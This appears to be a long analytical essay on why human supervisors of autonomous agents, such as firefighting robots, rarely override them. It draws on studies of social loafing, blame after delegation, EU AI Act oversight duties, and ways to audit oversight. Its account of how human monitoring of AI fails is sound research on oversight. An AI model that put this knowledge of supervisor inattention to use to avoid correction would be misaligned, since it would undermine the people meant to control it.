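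These estimates may not transfer well to supervisors. Recycling is a private choice with small and distant effects, while a supervisor has a job to do and a victim in front of her, which could make felt responsibility matter more. On the other hand, Bamberg and Möser used self-reported behaviour, and people who call themselves responsible may exaggerate how often they act on it. Some researchers also think that people act on their moral norms only if they feel responsible. If so, responsibility could be essential for some people even though, on average, it predicts little by itself.

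Felt responsibility has a larger role in research on employees. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, combined studies of when people speak up at work. Felt responsibility was by far the most important predictor among job-related attitudes and perceptions. This ranking covers only one group of predictors, though, and the best of a group can still be weak. The feeling in such research may also differ from a supervisor's. *Entrepreneurs’ Felt Responsibility for Constructive Change and Entrepreneurial Performance* describes felt responsibility for change as responsibility that people assume for themselves rather than are assigned. A supervisor whose employer put her on the rota has been assigned responsibility, but she may never come to feel it.

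Chamberlin and colleagues also distinguish promotive voice (suggesting improvements) from prohibitive voice (objecting to something harmful). Employees who suggested improvements tended to perform better in their jobs, while those who raised objections tended to perform worse. The correlation does not establish the cause, and poor performers may have more to object to. But overriding an agent is closer to an objection than to a suggestion, and a supervisor who expects her employer to see it as poor performance has another reason not to intervene.

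## Shared duty, expected blame and legal responsibility

A supervisor is rarely the only one who could act or take the blame. Working with an agent may make her effort seem less necessary. It can also change how much blame she would get for a bad outcome, depending on whether she overruled the agent or left it alone.

### Effort in a team

Diffusion of responsibility means that each party feels less duty to act when several could. A related effect is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the classic examples of people clapping more quietly or pulling less hard on a rope when others do it with them. People loaf more if their partner performs well, if they are repeating work the partner has already done, and if nobody can tell how much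 each of them contributed. A supervisor who checks a reliable robot is in much the same position, since the log records her overrides but not how carefully she looked.

Loafing matters because organisations rely on the second check. If two inspectors each catch 70% of defects independently, together they catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If the second inspector makes less effort and catches 40%, together they catch 82%.

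*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether a robot partner has this effect. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long. Twenty-two students worked alone, and the other 20 received images on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects. The robot made no errors in the first three quarters of the task but missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last quarter.

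Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and students working with the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups searched about 90% of each image and took about the same time. Both groups also agreed with the statement "I felt responsible for the task", and they gave similar ratings for responsibility, effort and performance.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a supervisor could feel responsible and look at every message, yet still miss the decision that needed her intervention, without noticing that she was making less effort.

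The evidence for this is fairly weak. The published p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.06. The result may also have nothing to do with shared responsibility, because people tend to miss things they rarely find. The robot's partners had searched 240 images without an unmarked defect, while the students working alone had found dozens of defects by then. Reminding supervisors of their duty might reduce loafing, but it would do little for people who have lost practice at spotting mistakes.

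Despite the lapse in attention, the robot's partners let through fewer than 2 of the 96 defects, assuming they left its correct marks in place, while students working alone missed about 19. A less attentive check of a good robot can therefore be much safer than a careful person working without one. This may not hold for moral decisions, which people supervise partly because nobody expects the robot to be so reliable.

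### Human partners compared

The robot experiment had no group with a human partner. In the closest comparable experiment, Cymek had 57 people search images for the letter E. Some worked alone, some went first in a team of two, and some went second and saw marks they thought their partner had made. The marks were correct until the last quarter, when nine letters had no mark.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
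|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 |
| Letters found in the last quarter (out of 9) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many letters they found. So this experiment gives little evidence that a human partner made anybody loaf, and it cannot show whether a robot has a weaker or stronger effect. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, people doing two other tasks at the same time checked much less when they went second. A supervisor with several victims to think about is in a situation closer to that one.

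Cymek and colleagues describe a study by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which participants packed cotton balls into gift bags alone, with a person or with a robot. Output was about the same in all three conditions, but participants who worked with a robot tended to say they had made the least effort.

How designers present an agent might also matter. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of group discussions with a generative AI, some participants reported less loafing when the interface put the AI at a "roundtable" with the group than when it used a "peripheral" or "breakout" layout. Participants in another role reported no such difference. The study also relied on people's ratings of their own effort, and in the circuit-board experiment such ratings did not show who was missing defects.

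An agent can probably make people check less attentively, but it is unclear whether it does so by weakening their sense of duty, as a human partner might. The students in the circuit-board study reported feeling responsible in both conditions, so trust in the robot or a lack of practice would explain their results at least as well.

### Blame after delegating

People may also hold back because they expect less blame for the agent's mistakes than for their own. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether delegating to a machine reduces punishment. Their 149 participants solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was another person for some participants and, for others, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participants whose payment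 was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's payment by up to 40 units (€4). The table shows the average adjustment after a wrong answer.

| Whose answer was wrong | When the delegate was a person | When the delegate was an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| The delegate's | +8.26 | +12.96 |

Participants were significantly more generous to a decision-maker when an algorithm had failed than when the decision-maker had. They were not more generous when a human delegate had failed. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

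That conclusion requires a comparison that the paper does not report. Delegating to the algorithm gained decision-makers 4.43 units after a failure, while delegating to a person gained them 0.97. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives p ≈ 0.2 for the difference between these gains, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also gave 3.22 units more for delegating to the algorithm when the answer was right, though this difference was not significant. They may have approved of using the algorithm in general, rather than excusing people for its mistakes. On average, even decision-makers who failed received a small reward rather than a penalty.

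Decision-makers did not clearly take advantage of the leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, but the difference was not significant, and the sample was too small to reliably detect a gap of ten points. In two much larger experiments with 5,639 participants in total, Hüholt and Szech found that people facing a real moral decision delegated it significantly more often to an AI than to another person.

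Kneer and Christen (2024) found a different pattern of blame in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. They asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, who is either human or an AI, commits a war crime by bombing surrendering soldiers instead. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

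They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by between 0.6 and 1.2 standard deviations depending on the country. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The average for general and pilot together did not differ significantly between the human team and the human-robot team. The general thus took on much of the responsibility that participants did not assign to the AI. (In one sentence of their discussion, Kneer and Christen describe people as partly excusing the commander of an AI. Their results show the opposite.)

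These findings can both be right. The general's responsibility depends on how much responsibility a subordinate can bear, and people think an AI can bear less than a human pilot. The puzzle-solvers' payments depended on whether they themselves had failed or had relied on something else that failed. A supervisor could get more blame for a robot's decision than for a human colleague's, but less than if she had made the same decision herself.

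*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) tested scenarios from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which a person's decision appeared racially biased. Participants held the person less responsible if an AI had contributed to the decision, and about equally responsible whether the adviser was an AI or a human. An AI's involvement can make someone look less guilty of discrimination, even to people who expect the AI to be inaccurate.

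### When blame favours leaving the agent alone

Suppose a supervisor cares only about avoiding blame. She does better to leave a decision with the agent if

p·L < q·O + c

Here p is the probability that the agent's decision turns out badly, and q is the probability that hers does. L is the blame she would get for a bad outcome she allowed, O is the blame she would get if her own override turned out badly, and c is the burden of making any override, such as the time to write a report. If c is negligible, she intervenes only when p/q is greater than O/L.

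For example, say the robot has a 30% chance of making a disastrous choice about a victim and she has a 20% chance. For the victim's sake, she should take over. But suppose people would blame her twice as much for a disaster after she takes over as for one after she leaves the robot alone. Her expected blame is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units if she takes over and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 if she doesn't, so she can expect less blame by letting the robot decide.

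No experiment has measured O and L for supervisors of a moral agent, but *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) gives an idea of how severely going against advice can be punished. Decision-makers could keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first received advice from an AI or a person. Then 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans, could each spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing the decision-makers, who lost three points for every point spent.

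| Advice | Points spent punishing a selfish choice | Points spent punishing a generous choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 1.92 |
| AI advised the selfish choice | 4.33 | 2.21 |
| AI advised the generous choice | 6.03 | 1.74 |

Evaluators punished decision-makers almost equally whether an AI or a person had given the advice. They rated selfish decision-makers who had followed an AI as more responsible than those who had followed a person, but did not punish them more.

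A selfish choice against the AI's advice drew 1.4 times as much punishment as one that followed it. If O/L were also 1.4, the supervisor in the example would face 0.28 units of blame for taking over and 0.3 for leaving the robot alone. The difference is so small that she would intervene only if an override didn't also require her to write a report. The comparison is only suggestive, because someone who ignores good advice to be selfish has chosen to do wrong, while a supervisor whose override fails may have made an honest mistake.

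More surprisingly, evaluators punished people slightly more, by about half a point, for giving to charity against the AI's advice than for following its advice to give. This suggests that overruling bad advice for a good reason does not always earn credit. Also, when a supervisor's override prevents a disaster, nobody may realise it.

Taking over may also raise O by making her the one who carries out the decision. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told the other to make money, and the other decided to do it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether that was the human or the AI.

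How much people blame a supervisor for inaction depends on what they expect of the supervisor. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) describes a study of a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. So people do not always judge inaction more leniently than action. If an organisation treats the robot's proposal as the normal course, overriding it will seem to need an excuse. If the organisation tells everyone that the supervisor must check each rescue decision, failing to check will look worse.

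Her expected L also depends on whether people trace a missed intervention to her. The log records an override under her name, but people may take a missed intervention for the robot's mistake. If they trace only half of the missed interventions to her, her expected L halves, and the robot has to be twice as likely to fail before she has a selfish reason to step in.

All of this assumes that supervisors anticipate how others will judge them, and the evidence for that is mixed. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. These managers evidently did not consider a machine the best thing to blame. Supervisors who expect the full blame whether or not they intervene have much less reason to leave the agent alone.

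### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her analogy the blamed person protects the technology or the company behind it.

Other philosophers worry that there will be no suitable person to blame. Kneer and Christen summarise Robert Sparrow's argument that an autonomous weapon cannot be morally responsible, and that neither its programmer nor its commander can fairly be held responsible for a choice they could not control. This leaves a responsibility gap. John Danaher added that people still want to punish somebody and may pick the wrong target. Feier and colleagues note that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona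 in 2018, residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection with her death. When a named supervisor is on duty, people have a much easier target.

The evidence supports the crumple zone as a risk rather than a general rule. The earlier survey of car crashes found that people blame drivers for accidents that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In the bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, people held the human more responsible with an AI partner, even though nothing in the story suggested that the human had caused the mistake. But people also blame machines. In the war-crime study, the AI's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, and participants held the general less responsible than a human pilot for the same bombing.

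A supervisor in a moral crumple zone may have much to fear but no reason to act differently. In the formula, p and q are equal for her because, without real control, she cannot make a bad outcome less likely. Increasing L and O by the same proportion will not change which option is better for her, but it could make her more anxious and might persuade good candidates to avoid the job.

Blame works better as an incentive if she does have control and people judge her equally for what she does and what she allows (O = L). If overriding also carries no extra burden, she protects herself from blame by choosing whichever option is less likely to end badly, which is also the safer option for the victim.

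### Whether accountability helps

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. They expect it to make supervisors more attentive but also more stressed. Accountability could even make supervisors intervene less. A supervisor who must file a report after each override may accept the agent's output if she cannot easily put her doubts into words.

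Cymek's experiment, in which people searched images for the letter E, includes a small test of the benefit of accountability. First inspectors, who knew that their partner would see their marks, spent 17% longer on each image than people working alone, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.07). They also found more letters and made more than twice as many false alarms, though neither difference was significant. If these differences are real, accountability may have made people more willing to mark something rather than better at telling a letter from background noise.

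That could still be worthwhile for the supervisor of a firefighting robot, because a needless takeover usually does less harm than a missed one. But the inspectors were marking images for a human partner, not overruling an agent, so the result may not apply to robot supervisors.

Which decisions the supervisor has to explain probably matters as much as whether she has to explain any. If the brigade asks for reasons only when she overrides the robot, the requirement adds to c and favours accepting the robot's proposal. If it also asked about a random sample of the decisions she left alone, she would need a reason for either choice, and "the robot proposed it" would seem a weak one.

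Too much pressure to show involvement also has risks. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed oversight jobs may overwrite outputs to feel needed. They also describe a conflict of roles in hiring, where a manager who must invite the best candidates may also have to correct an AI's unfairness, sometimes only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Making her accountable for the quality of the hires would discourage the interventions her oversight role requires.

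### Legal duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override the output or halt the system.

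At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for other high-risk systems to August 2028. The oversight duty itself did not change. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the law will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026) thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and complains in *A Frozen Clock and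 a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). It does not specify how often the human should intervene. If a supervisor has the training, authority and working button that the law requires, never intervening does not by itself show a breach. The law also provides little guidance on who pays when she fails. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims involving AI easier to prove, and it has not proposed a successor. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, contracts will have to settle whether a human safeguard is real, if anything does.

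Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", a bank that has an employee approve each loan refusal could say that a person made the decision. If the test were only whether a human took part, the bank could avoid the restriction by using an employee who approves every refusal without looking, which would not help the applicant.

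### Testing whether oversight works

According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the risk, the self-control to choose an action and carry it out, and intentions that fit the role, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. The first three together make her morally responsible, and they largely match the control and knowledge conditions described earlier. An employer can give someone a title and a duty to answer for failures, but doing so creates none of the four. A morally responsible overseer can also do harm. Their example is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer intervenes often and would meet a standard based on the number of overrides.

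The definition does not include feeling responsible. A supervisor would count as effective if she wanted the victims to survive and had the power and knowledge to help, even if she felt no special responsibility. She would not count if she had fallen behind on her messages and so lacked that knowledge, however responsible she felt.

An auditor therefore has to find out whether the conditions hold in practice. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This takes little effort, but the overseer can meet every item and still miss the dangerous decisions. The firefighting robot would do quite well on such a list, since it explained its allocations and gave participants a button to change them, yet they took over only about 27% of the decisions they should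 have.

The alternative is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This gives direct evidence, but it needs people with research training, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test after the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so for decisions about people's lives it would be safer to test in any case.

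Testing whether a supervisor reliably catches an agent's bad decisions can require observing hundreds of decisions. Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% confident that a supervisor catches at least 90% of the bad ones. Even if the supervisor misses none, the test must include 29 bad decisions, because someone who catches exactly 90% would have a 4.7% chance of catching all 29 (0.9²⁹). If 5% of the agent's decisions are bad, the auditor would need to observe about 580 decisions for each supervisor.

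The auditor could save time by planting extra bad decisions, as airports insert fake threats into X-ray images of luggage. But people miss rare targets more often than common ones, so a supervisor who sees a bad decision every few minutes during the test may catch a larger share of them than she would on a normal shift. Airports avoid this problem by planting the threats during ordinary work, without telling screeners which bags will contain them. A fire brigade could plant bad decisions in exercises, but it can hardly plant one about a victim during a real fire.

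## Whether a low override rate shows a failure to act on responsibility

When Verhagen and colleagues write that participants "struggled to act upon their assumed responsibility", their evidence is that participants took over only about 27% of the decisions a human should have made. To get from this number to a failure, they need three premises:

1. Participants took themselves to be responsible.
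2. A human should have made the decisions that participants left with the robot.
3. Participants could have taken those decisions over.

The premises also have to be true of the same decisions. If each of the three is true of 80% of the decisions that participants left alone, all three could be true together of anywhere from 40% to 80% of them, depending on how much the exceptions overlap. The conclusion could therefore be wrong about most of these decisions even though each premise is true of most of them.

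### Responsibility for outcomes and a duty to decide

Verhagen and colleagues published no separate responsibility ratings, but even high ratings would not show that a low override rate was a failure to act on responsibility. The ratings would concern bad outcomes, such as losing victims, and a supervisor can accept responsibility for those outcomes without thinking that she has to make any particular decision.

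Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that many of our responsibilities are mainly for outcomes. Parents must make sure their young children are fed, and a ship's captain must get everyone on board safely to their destination, but neither has to do all the work personally. A father whose children eat at their grandmother's on Tuesdays is doing his job if he has good reason to think she feeds them, checks now and then, and cooks himself if she stops. A supervisor who thinks of the robot this way could feel fully responsible for the victims and rarely override it. She would have had little cause for regret in the simulation, since most participants rescued every victim.

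The best reply is that responsibility for an outcome includes checking on it. A father who never asks whether his children have eaten is irresponsible even if they happen to be full, and so is a supervisor who ignores the robot's messages during a successful rescue. But the override rate doesn't show who was checking.

The word "assumed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that participants had taken on responsibility or that the researchers presumed they had it. Participants presumably accepted some responsibility when they agreed to supervise the robots, but they may not have felt it when a decision came up.

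### Inferring responsibility from takeovers

Elsewhere in the paper, Verhagen and colleagues treat the takeovers as evidence of responsibility, both when discussing the effect of explaining consequences and when concluding that people want to take responsibility for sensitive decisions.

This makes the argument circular. If taking responsibility for a decision just means taking it over, nobody can take responsibility and then fail to act on it. By that definition, a participant who took over 27% of the decisions took responsibility for those decisions and none of the others. To show that people failed to act on their responsibility, researchers need evidence of that responsibility that is independent of how often they took over decisions.

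Verhagen and colleagues could reply that a supervisor accepts a general responsibility when the mission starts, then takes on particular decisions as they arise. This distinction would remove the contradiction, but they would still need evidence of the general responsibility. The interviews provide a little, since some participants gave responsibility as a reason for taking over. But participants' reasons for holding back were mostly about trust, so that evidence is missing for the decisions not to intervene, which are the ones that matter to the argument.

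### Whether intervening creates the feeling

If participants who reported more responsibility after the mission had also taken over more decisions, the takeovers might have caused the feeling. For example, if everyone started at 4 on the seven-point scale and each takeover added half a point, someone who never took over would end at 4, and someone who took over four times would end at 6. The ratings would correlate perfectly with the number of takeovers, even though the feeling had not prompted any of them.

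The drone experiment makes this plausible. Faas and colleagues set how many actions each participant could choose from, then compared the groups' responsibility ratings with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's answers. With 274 participants, the number of available actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings of the human's responsibility (H = 98.87) and 4% for the system's (H = 11.35). So a person's room to act can strongly affect how responsible they feel. However, a supervisor who leaves a decision with the robot could also have acted, and the experiment did not test whether acting makes people feel more responsible.

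Trust could also produce the correlation between felt responsibility and intervention, even if neither affects the other. In the chapter *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), Devitt suggests that operators may feel more responsible when they trust automation too little, and less responsible when they defer to it. If this conjecture is right, a distrustful supervisor would both feel more responsible and take over more often.

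### Leaving a decision to a competent agent

Verhagen and colleagues based their standard for which decisions needed a human on how comfortable 54 other people felt about a robot making them. Their discomfort is a reason to involve a human, but a supervisor who disagrees isn't obliged to intervene. The researchers do not mention telling participants about the threshold of 4.2, so participants were probably not knowingly breaking a rule.

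*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on people who supervise swarms of rescue drones, draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie to distinguish people who are overloaded or lack the competence to do better from those who culpably violate a norm and those who reasonably disagree with it. All three count as missed interventions in the firefighting experiment. A participant who judged that a competent robot could make the decision may simply have disagreed with the 54 raters.

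She might even have done her duty by delegating. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016), in *The Transfer of Duties*, imagine an isolated community of a hundred poor people after an earthquake. Ten have lost everything, and none of the others can help them much alone. One of the others, Tui, can discharge her duty by passing it to a group that will help on her behalf. She has to do four things:

- do what she can to bring about a group that is able to help
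- want the group to help on her behalf
- tell the group that she wants this
- do what she can to reach a reasonable belief that it will actually help.

If Tui does all this, she has done her original duty even if the group then fails. If she finds out about the failure, she acquires a new duty.

By analogy, a participant who considered the robot's record and deliberately let it decide could have acted responsibly, however the decision turned out. A participant who never looked at the messages could not claim this, because she had not formed a reasonable belief about what the robot would do. Collins and Lawford-Smith make a similar point about groups that help people without being asked. If a group acts in a person's name when she never wanted it to, her duty may disappear, but she gets no credit for discharging it.

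The analogy with Tui is imperfect because she passes her duty to a group that can have duties of its own, while a robot presumably can't. A supervisor who relies on a robot is more like a captain using an autopilot, who still has the duty to get the ship home. The fire brigade can have duties, but it assigned the supervisor her role. Collins and Lawford-Smith hold that members must use the roles a group gives them to make sure the group does its duty, which can include doing other members' parts if they fail. By that standard, the supervisor may let the robot decide but has to keep checking it and take over when it fails.

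One may also object that some decisions should not be delegated, however competent the agent. A juror, for example, can't send a wiser friend to vote in her place. The participant who said that an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions apparently saw rescues this way. If such a person left a highly sensitive decision to the robot, she would fall short of her own standard as well as the researchers'. The argument is therefore strongest for participants who shared that standard, but the researchers did not ask participants before each decision who ought to make it.

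### Being able to intervene

Philosophers have worked out in some detail when a person is responsible for something she did not do. In *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, Clarke (2011) compares two versions of a case from earlier work by John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Harry Frankfurt. John sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to bother helping. In one version, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. In the other, the water is safe, but somebody is monitoring his thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help if he had seriously considered it. He doesn't seriously consider it, so the monitor does nothing.

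John could not have saved the child in either version, and he doesn't know about the sharks or the monitor. Yet Clarke thinks John can be responsible for not saving the child in the version with the monitor. In the version with the sharks, Clarke thinks John may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

To explain the difference, Clarke proposes that a person is responsible for not doing something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. John meets this condition in the version with the monitor, because nothing would have stopped him once he had formed the intention. (There is an exception for people who are responsible for their own inability, such as someone who released the sharks the day before.)

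In the last video of the drone experiment, participants were in much the same position as John with the sharks. Every action led to a crash, so by Clarke's condition they were not responsible for failing to prevent it, however responsible they felt. The firefighting participants, by contrast, had a working button and could have taken over a decision if they had intended to.

Clarke also requires that the person had the power to form the intention. A supervisor who never noticed the decision may have an excuse under this requirement. Only about half of the participants noticed that the robots differed, but this is weak evidence that people missed individual decisions, because a person can read every message and still fail to compare two missions.

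### Responsibility for what one did not notice

Not noticing a problem is often a poor excuse for not acting on it. Nelkin and Rickless describe a related philosophical puzzle in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*. Most people would blame someone who forgets a dog in a hot car, even though the person seems neither aware of the omission nor in control of it. If responsibility requires both awareness and control, it seems we ought not to blame them.

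A common answer is to trace the omission back to something the person did earlier. A supervisor who turned off her notifications, for example, could be to blame for the message she later missed. Clarke doubts that this is always necessary. He gives the example of planning to buy milk on the way home and forgetting, with nothing making him forget. He thinks he might be directly responsible for not buying the milk, without having done anything earlier that led to the lapse. (If the shop had no milk, he would be responsible at most for not trying to buy it.)

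Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, explain many such cases as failures of vigilance. People ought to keep track of certain things, and they can be to blame if they don't. Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, discusses a workman who throws building materials off a roof into a busy street without first looking down. Clarke argues that a person can be to blame for doing wrong out of ignorance even if she is not to blame for the ignorance itself. Fernando Rudy goes further in a paper on culpable ignorance and argues that people can directly control what they fail to know.

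These arguments apply especially to supervisors, whose job is to notice things. A supervisor may be in the room to watch for a message on a screen that a passer-by could overlook without doing anything wrong.

Overload probably excuses few of the missed interventions in the simulation. Each mission had about 13 decisions and usually lasted around 14 minutes, so participants faced roughly one decision every 65 seconds. With the more autonomous robot, operational control was the weakest component of the control score in only 12% of cases, compared with 26% for the other robot. A better excuse is that the robot classified the decisions it kept as not sensitive enough to need a human. A supervisor who believes this makes a mistake to which the designers contributed.

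"Struggled to act" is a misleading description of a failure of vigilance, even a blameworthy one, because a supervisor who never noticed the decision was not struggling with anything. The phrase fits a case of Clarke's much better, in which a novice surgeon intends to make a cut right away but briefly does nothing. The equivalent in the simulation would be a participant who thinks she must take over, has the button in front of her and can't bring herself to press it. This may have happened, but it doesn't fit the reasons most participants gave.

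A low override rate can still be a warning about the team, even if no supervisor is at fault. Longo summarises four "responsibility gaps" identified by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. Three concern blame and explanations after harm has occurred. The fourth, the active responsibility gap, arises when no human is sufficiently aware, capable or motivated to prevent the harm. A brigade could have this gap even if all its supervisors trust the robot in good faith, and their good faith would not reduce the risk to victims.

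### A study that could separate the explanations

To find out why supervisors don't override decisions, researchers would need to know what each supervisor felt and believed before deciding whether to intervene. They could use the firefighting simulation with four changes.

Before the mission, each participant would read descriptions of a few dozen situations and say whether a human or the robot ought to decide in each. Researchers could use her answers to estimate the threshold above which she thinks a human ought to decide, and count a personal miss each time she left a decision above it to the robot. A participant who thinks robots may decide about rescues would then have few personal misses, even if she rarely took over.

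During the mission, the simulation would pause before some randomly chosen decisions, and the participant would say how far it was up to her to check the decision and take it over if necessary. After some of the other decisions, she would say what the robot had just decided, which would show whether she had noticed.

Researchers would also have to vary felt responsibility at random. For half the decisions, the robot's message could include the line "It is up to you to check this decision." The line would have to appear equally often with good and bad proposals, so that participants could not take it as a hint that the robot was wrong. Changing the number of available actions, as Faas and colleagues did, would be less suitable because it also changes what the supervisor can do.

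Finally, the analysis would compare each person's decisions with her other decisions. Some people like to be in charge, and comparing them with more easygoing participants would confuse personality with the effect of feeling responsible. Devitt's suggestion that the feeling varies from one decision point to another is a further reason to compare decisions within each person. A simple model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·F + c·J + d·F·J

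where p is the probability that a given supervisor takes over a given decision, and a is her personal baseline. F is how much more responsible she feels for this decision than she does on average, and J is 1 if her own standard calls for a human and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of felt responsibility is b when she thinks the robot may decide and b + d when she thinks a human should. If the feeling moves people to do what they believe they ought to, b + d should be clearly above zero.

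The random reminder is necessary because the model alone would not prove that the feeling causes takeovers. Suppose the reminder raised felt responsibility by 1.5 points and takeovers from 27% to 33%. Each point of feeling would then produce about four percentage points more takeovers, if the reminder affected takeovers only through the feeling. The reminder might also make people expect more blame or trust the robot less, so researchers should ask about both.

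The explanations predict different results:

| Why supervisors leave decisions alone | Ratings before those decisions | Personal misses | Other results to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| They feel responsible but fail to act | high | many, including decisions they noticed | the reminder changes little |
| They don't feel responsible for the robot's decisions | low | many | the reminder raises both ratings and takeovers |
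| They responsibly delegate | high for the mission's outcome | few | they take over more after seeing the robot make a mistake |
| They don't notice | often missing, since the question itself would alert them | many, mostly in decisions they can't describe afterwards | a plain alert works as well as the reminder |

Reverse causation needs a separate test because it concerns where the feeling comes from and could be true alongside any of these explanations. The robot could hand some decisions to the supervisor at random. If making a decision creates felt responsibility, her ratings should rise afterwards, even though she did not choose to take over. If the feeling arises only after she acts, her ratings before a decision should not predict whether she takes it over, once researchers account for her earlier takeovers.

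Such a study would need many more decisions than the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in takeovers from 27% to 33%, researchers would need roughly 1,800 decisions that called for a human, or about 90 people who each faced 20. The 72 participants in the original experiment faced perhaps 290 such decisions with the more autonomous robot. Comparing each person with themselves might reduce the number needed somewhat. Researchers would also need enough decisions per person to see how participants differ, since one supervisor may have delegated carefully while another may have missed the decision because they were looking elsewhere on the screen.
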